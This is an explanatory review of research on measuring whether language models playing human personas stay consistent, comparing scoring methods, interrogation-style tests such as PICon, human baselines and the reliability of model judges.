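Researchers increasingly use language models in place of people, for example as practice patients for therapists or as respondents in social science. The model has to play the same person throughout, and a contradiction can spoil the data. One recent study scored every line that these role-playing models produced in conversation with another model. A second study had a model question the role-players, and interviewed 63 real people in the same way.

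### Scoring every line

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, had two models converse in three settings. One model received a written persona and played a chat partner, student or therapy patient. The other played a second chat partner, teacher or therapist. The student personas covered 27 learning styles, and the 100 patient personas had conditions such as anxiety or grief. Three small open models produced conversations of 10 to 60 lines, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B judged them.

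The judge J(x, y) gives 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they are not. For a persona P and the role-player's lines r₁ … r_T, there are three scores:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ)

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), where the minimum is over all earlier lines i < t

question-and-answer = (1/TK) Σ Σ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

Only the line-to-line score measures contradiction as defined at the start. Because it takes the minimum over earlier lines, a line scores 0 if it conflicts with any of them. If one of ten lines does so, the overall score is 8/9, or 0.89. For the question-and-answer score, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, with correct answers aₖ. The program asks the role-player these questions in a separate prompt that includes the persona and the conversation up to turn t, then compares the role-player's answers âₜₖ with the correct ones.

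The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three small models.

| Role | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Question-and-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

As a chat partner, Llama strayed from its persona in 38% of its lines but contradicted an earlier line in only 1%, so it had evidently taken on a different persona and kept to it.

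Llama contradicted itself in almost a third of its lines when playing a patient. The other two models scored at least 0.90 on line-to-line consistency in every role. Abdulhai and colleagues describe scores on this measure as uniformly high, which doesn't fit Llama's 0.68 and 0.80. They mention that simulated patients tend to be "cured" after a few turns, which could explain the low patient score. But a patient who says "I feel hopeless" and later "I feel a little better" may have changed, so both statements can be true. The researchers acknowledge that their scores may penalise such changes.

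They then trained Llama with reinforcement learning, using the prompt-to-line score as the reward. The score rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. A language model did the scoring in both training and evaluation, but people who rated ten of the new conversations also found an improvement. However, the reward compares each line only with the persona and does not measure whether the line answers what the other speaker asked.

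### From conversation to interrogation

Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, took their method from a 1954 CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. The police asked connected questions about the details of a person's life, confronted the person with outside facts, and had them tell the same story repeatedly. PICon does the same to a persona agent, meaning a chatbot that plays a particular person. A questioner model takes the place of the partner bot, and the session runs like this:

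1. The program asks ten opening questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They cover birth year, children, education, occupation and similar facts.
2. GPT-5 asks 40 follow-up questions, each based on what the agent has already said. If the agent says it has a job, GPT-5 may ask for the company, then the job title, the manager's name and the route to work.
3. After each answer, GPT-5.1 picks out names and claims that a web search could check. GPT-5 searches for them and asks the agent to confirm that the result is what it meant.
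4. The program asks the ten opening questions again.
5. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the complete transcript.

The questioner is told to assume the identity is false and to keep each question under 16 words. It should change the subject after five or more questions, or after two answers of "I don't know", and later return to old claims in different words. It must not reveal that it has noticed a contradiction.

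In the paper's illustration, an agent says it is a full-time professor at Berkeley and taught the course CS 161. The questioner finds the course online, and the agent confirms it is the right one. When the questioner asks whether the position is full-time, the agent says it is an adjunct, part-time professor.

Unlike AIH's off-record questions, PICon's questions and answers stay in the context, because each question builds on the previous answer. This lets the questioner follow a claim much further than AIH can, but the answers are no longer independent. Once the agent has claimed to be both full-time and part-time, anything else it says about its hours will conflict with one of those claims. The judge is instructed to report an old conflict again only if the new answer repeats it, so one slip can still count more than once.

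### Scoring evasion as well as contradiction

An agent can avoid contradicting itself by saying nothing definite, which lowers its contradiction rate in AIH. PICon therefore calculates two figures. (A turn here is a question and its answer.) Cooperativeness is the share of the T turns in which the agent gives a substantive answer:

S_coop = substantive answers / T

The non-contradiction rate counts from the first substantive answer, at turn t*:

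S_nc = 1 − contradictory answers after t* / (T − t*)

Internal consistency is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower figure:

IC = 2 × S_coop × S_nc / (S_coop + S_nc)

Suppose an agent gives substantive answers to 10 of 50 questions, including the first, and contradicts itself twice. Its cooperativeness is 10/50 = 0.20 and its non-contradiction rate is 1 − 2/49 = 0.96. Its internal consistency is 2 × 0.20 × 0.96 / 1.16 = 0.33, whereas the ordinary average of the two scores would be 0.58.

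These invented counts match the average figures for Consistent LLM, the group of agents based on the training method of Abdulhai and colleagues. The group's published score is 0.31 instead of 0.33, apparently because Kim and colleagues scored each agent before averaging. Consistent LLM often gave replies irrelevant to the question, perhaps partly because its training had rewarded lines that fitted the persona whether or not they answered anything.

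Kim and colleagues tested ten agents from each of eight groups. Five groups ran on Gemini 3 Flash with different kinds of persona description. The other three were Consistent LLM and OpenCharacter, which are models with special training, and Character.ai, a commercial service. For comparison, 63 people used a chat window to answer the same opening questions and then follow-ups based on their own answers.

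| Group | Non-contradiction rate | Cooperativeness | Internal consistency | Same answer on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
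| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

People had the highest internal consistency, at 0.90, and Kim and colleagues conclude that no agent yet matches a real person's all-round consistency. People came first because they answered more of the questions, although the judge found contradictions in 6% of their answers, a higher rate than in five of the eight groups of agents.

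The combined score can also put agents in a questionable order. Character.ai contradicted itself in 25% of its answers and Twin 2K 500 in only 2%, yet Character.ai ranks well above it because it answered twice as many questions. This makes sense for a researcher who needs a simulated respondent, since one who won't answer provides no data, but less sense for an ordinary chatbot. If an agent's persona doesn't mention a manager, answering "I don't know" lowers its score, while inventing a name raises it as long as the agent sticks to that name.

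The two figures are more useful separately, though evasion still raises the non-contradiction rate. In the worked example, two contradictions in ten substantive answers gave a non-contradiction rate of 0.96. Dividing by substantive answers would not fix this, because an answer can be both irrelevant and contradictory. OpenCharacter, for example, contradicted itself in 46% of its answers but gave a substantive reply to only 11% of the questions.

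Differences between the better groups are uncertain because each had only ten agents. When Kim and colleagues drew new personas as a check, Descriptive Persona scored 0.83, the same as Nemotron, instead of 0.73. The two specially trained groups did too poorly for chance to explain, but this doesn't show that training is worse than a good persona description, because Consistent LLM started from a small model and the described personas ran on a much more capable one.

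The human average is more precise, but it doesn't represent people in general. Kim and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, and most participants were Koreans in their twenties to forties, answering in English. Participants knew the structure of the questions beforehand and could skip any of them, so they probably evaded some to protect their privacy. The researchers stopped recruiting when the averages no longer changed significantly from one wave to the next. This is a weak check because both averages in each comparison included everyone from the earlier waves.

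The web searches instead test whether an agent's claims about the outside world are true. For example, one agent named a master's programme that a real business school does not offer. The score combines the share of claims that the search did not refute with the share of turns that contained a claim to check. Character.ai scored highest, at 0.71, compared with 0.66 for people. The searches refuted far more of its claims than of people's, but it scored higher because it made more claims that could be checked.

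### Contradictions that no pair of statements reveals

AIH compares an answer with one earlier statement, and the utterance-pair detector of Nie and colleagues also compares two statements at a time. Kim and colleagues give an example that both would miss, because the contradiction appears only when three statements are combined. An agent named the spouse listed on its marriage certificate, said that this person died on October 26, 2004, and said that the certificate was dated June 27, 2018.

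Any two of these statements can be true together. The agent could have lost a spouse in 2004, or married the named person in 2018. If only the death and the wedding date were known, the wedding could have been to someone else. The three cannot all be true, because the named person would have married 14 years after dying.

Checking every combination of answers would quickly become impractical, since fifty answers form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. PICon instead gives the judge the whole history and asks whether the latest answer is compatible with everything before it. Abdulhai and colleagues also give their judge the earlier lines, but they ask it to list individual lines that clash with the new one, and in the marriage case no single line does.

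One example doesn't show how common such contradictions are. They are probably more common in chained questioning than in small talk, because the questioner keeps asking for details about the same few people and events.

### Repeated questions, longer sessions and single topics

The retest at the end of the session resembles the repeated questions other researchers use to study the effect of conversation length. It should be easy, because the agent's first answers are still in the context. Four of the eight groups scored 0.89 or between 0.93 and 0.98. But Character.ai, Consistent LLM and OpenCharacter often changed basic facts, and one agent gave its birth year first as 1999 and then as 1944. People lost some points because the judge counted replies such as "I already answered that" as inconsistent.

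Kim and colleagues also asked the opening questions again in a new session, where the agents could not see their earlier answers. Agreement with the first answers fell from 0.98 to 0.82 for Descriptive Persona and from 0.95 to 0.79 for Twin 2K 500, so seeing those answers had helped them. OpenCharacter's score rose from 0.14 to 0.59. The 40 follow-up questions in the original session had evidently reduced its consistency more than seeing its earlier answers had improved it, though some of the failures at the end of that session may have been irrelevant replies rather than changed facts.

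In a separate test, the researchers varied the number of turns. Internal consistency and retest scores declined slightly in most groups as sessions grew longer, while the ranking stayed largely the same. The researchers suggest that scores fell because the growing history takes up much of the model's context. But later answers also have more earlier statements to conflict with, so even a bot that was equally reliable throughout would contradict itself more often towards the end.

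Kim and colleagues also tried keeping the whole session on one subject, either the agent's current activity, its field of work or its education. Average internal consistency fell from 0.69 to between 0.59 and 0.64. This test used one persona per group and three of the ten opening subjects, and they warn that the results don't support conclusions about whole groups. One agent from Twin 2K 500 caused more than half of the drop on current activity and field of work. It scored 0.63 in the standard session, 0.18 on its activity and 0.11 on its field of work, but 0.88 on education.

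When questions went deeper, some agents stopped giving useful answers, while others kept answering and invented details that they later contradicted. The Character.ai agent invented and contradicted details, and its score fell from 0.75 to as low as 0.49. Agents with broader personas, such as the one from Nemotron, held up better. A developer could use single-topic sessions to find which parts of a persona need more detail.

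### What an interrogation costs

Questioning and judging one agent cost $0.54 to $1.59 and took 14 to 187 minutes, depending on the group. At these rates, the main test of 80 agents cost about $80 and took about 70 hours of computing, some of which can run in parallel. Replacing the questioner, extractor and judge with open models reduced the cost to one to five cents per agent, mostly for web searches. The absolute scores changed, but the general pattern across groups remained.

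Each of the 63 human participants received $30 for a session of roughly 40 to 60 minutes, for a total of $1,890. A developer doesn't have to repeat this comparison with people for every new agent. PICon replaces the interviewer's labour. Interviewing 80 agents by hand would take 53 to 80 hours, and somebody would still have to check 4,000 answers for contradictions.

Each contradiction costs more to find when the agent is more consistent. A session with a Nemotron agent cost $0.90 and, at a contradiction rate of 3%, produced about 1.5 reported contradictions. Some of those were probably false alarms, since no person checks the judge's decisions.

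### Language models as judges

Kim and colleagues chose their judge by comparing 13 language models with five people on 200 answers from four interviews. They measured agreement with a statistic called Gwet's AC1, which corrects for agreement by chance. For a yes-or-no decision it is:

AC1 = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

Here pₐ is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and π is the share to which they say "yes", averaged over the two judges. Agreement between people was 0.885. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people was 0.829, and the other models ranged from 0.481 to 0.808. Newer models were not always better; Gemini 3 Flash reached only 0.681.

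A judge can reach an AC1 as high as 0.829 without finding any contradictions. If 12% of the answers are contradictory, the average rate across the eight groups, a judge that never reports a contradiction agrees with a perfect judge on 88% of the answers and has an AC1 of 0.86. Separate figures for the share of contradictions found and the share of false alarms would be more informative.

The agreement figures of Abdulhai and colleagues have a similar weakness. Their judge agreed with people on 90% to 94% of line-to-line decisions, where most lines were consistent anyway. For the question-and-answer score in ordinary chat, agreement was only 49.6%. The researchers report that the judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, by 80% to 73% on average according to their tables. (Their text gives 77% and 69%.)

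*VISTA* tested several models as judges on 250 conversations that ended in a self-contradiction and 250 that did not. GPT-5 found 86.8% of the contradictions, and 91.6% of the contradictions it reported were real. GPT-4o found 63.6% and DeepSeek-V3 found 52.0%. Llama 3.1 8B found 94.4%, but only because it called nearly every conversation contradictory.

GPT-5's figures imply that it raised a false alarm on about 8% of the consistent conversations. If a chatbot contradicted itself in 3% of its answers, only about a quarter of GPT-5's reports of contradictions would be correct at the same error rates. The answers in the test came from replies that a detector had already marked as suspicious, so ordinary answers are probably easier to judge. PICon's judge flagged only 2% of the answers from DeepPersona, so its false-alarm rate there was at most 2%.

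Length alone no longer seems to be a serious obstacle for the better judges. In *TWIST*, Panda (2026) gave models the full record of a conversation of 369 to 689 turns, along with a draft message to one of the speakers, and asked whether the draft contradicted the record. Of the 161 drafts, 38 contradicted it, 61 plainly did not, and 62 only appeared to, for example because they acknowledged a change of mind.

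| Judge, with the full record | Contradictions found | False alarms, ordinary drafts | False alarms, misleading drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 95% | 5% | 8% |
| Gemini | 92% | 3% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 26% | 63% |

Claude and GPT-4o found the same number of contradictions, but GPT-4o objected to most of the harmless messages that looked suspicious. A test without such messages would have shown much less of this difference. Claude did much better with the surrounding conversation. When it received only the few most relevant turns, it found every contradiction but wrongly objected to half of the harmless messages that looked suspicious.

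These results probably overstate how well the judges detect contradictions. Panda, whose company sells one of the systems compared, and a second annotator removed 36 of the original 74 contradictions as unclear. GPT-4o flagged 71% of the contradictory drafts even without seeing any record, so many could be detected from their wording alone. The drafts are also messages from another person, so the test measures how well the judges find contradictions rather than how often chatbots contradict themselves.

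*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the task stricter. A judge sees two conversations about the same document, one of which has a single planted fault. It gets credit only if it correctly identifies the worse conversation, the faulty turn and the type of fault. Self-contradiction is one of the seven fault types. The researchers rated 21 models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of judging a given pair correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 1,959, and gpt-oss-20b scored lowest, at 762.

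The weak judges often classified self-contradictions and other faults as evasion. In a test like PICon, such a judge could make a bot that had contradicted itself seem uncooperative. The combined score might hardly change, but the developer would try to fix the wrong problem.

Results also depended on which model had written the conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second on pairs it had generated itself and seventh on those from Claude Opus 4.7. Opus ranked eleventh on GPT-5.5's pairs and third on its own. This is a reason for caution about PICon, where a Gemini model judged five groups of agents that also ran on Gemini. The advantage Tang and colleagues found was in spotting faults, which is different from being lenient, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Comparing the judge's decisions with people's, separately for each group of agents and for the human participants, would settle this.

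A developer can also reduce how much the judge has to remember. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) uses a language model to turn each reply into short facts, such as "skipping breakfast – slows – metabolism". Fixed rules then check new facts against old ones for negations, opposites and different numbers. If the user has asked for a change, the program ignores the old fact. The rules give the same result every time and identify the two conflicting facts, so errors are easy to check. But they compare facts in pairs, so they would miss the conflict in the marriage certificate example.

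### Does an interrogation predict ordinary use?

Few users ask a chatbot for the exact code of a course it claims to have taught, then ask about its manager and its commute. A chatbot that fails after 40 such questions may still be consistent in the conversations it was built for. The question types of 2022 involved the same trade-off between finding many contradictions and asking realistic questions.

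Results from people support the objection. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), logical contradictions averaged 0.00 in all five collections of human conversations, several of them from meetings. Under PICon's questioning, people contradicted themselves in 6% of their answers. Different judges and material may explain part of the gap, but the questioning probably does too. If such questioning makes people appear less consistent than they are in ordinary conversation, it may do the same to chatbots.

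Kim and colleagues have a good reply where agents stand in for people. A simulated patient who denies having any allergies and later describes a severe reaction to penicillin can mislead a trainee, even if the contradiction appears only after several questions. Doctors and researchers ask follow-up questions and need to know whether the answers will stay consistent. Ordinary conversation can also hide a weakness; Consistent LLM, for example, had done well in the conversations it was trained for but gave few usable answers under questioning.

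That reply justifies interrogation as a stress test. But a score of 0.81 doesn't measure how often users will encounter contradictions, or show that the agents would rank in the same order in normal use. To find out, researchers would have to hold ordinary conversations with the same eight groups and count the contradictions. They would also need to change the questions for a general assistant, which has no birth year or manager. They could ask it for a travel plan and then about the dates, budget and connections, so that each answer has to fit the plan.
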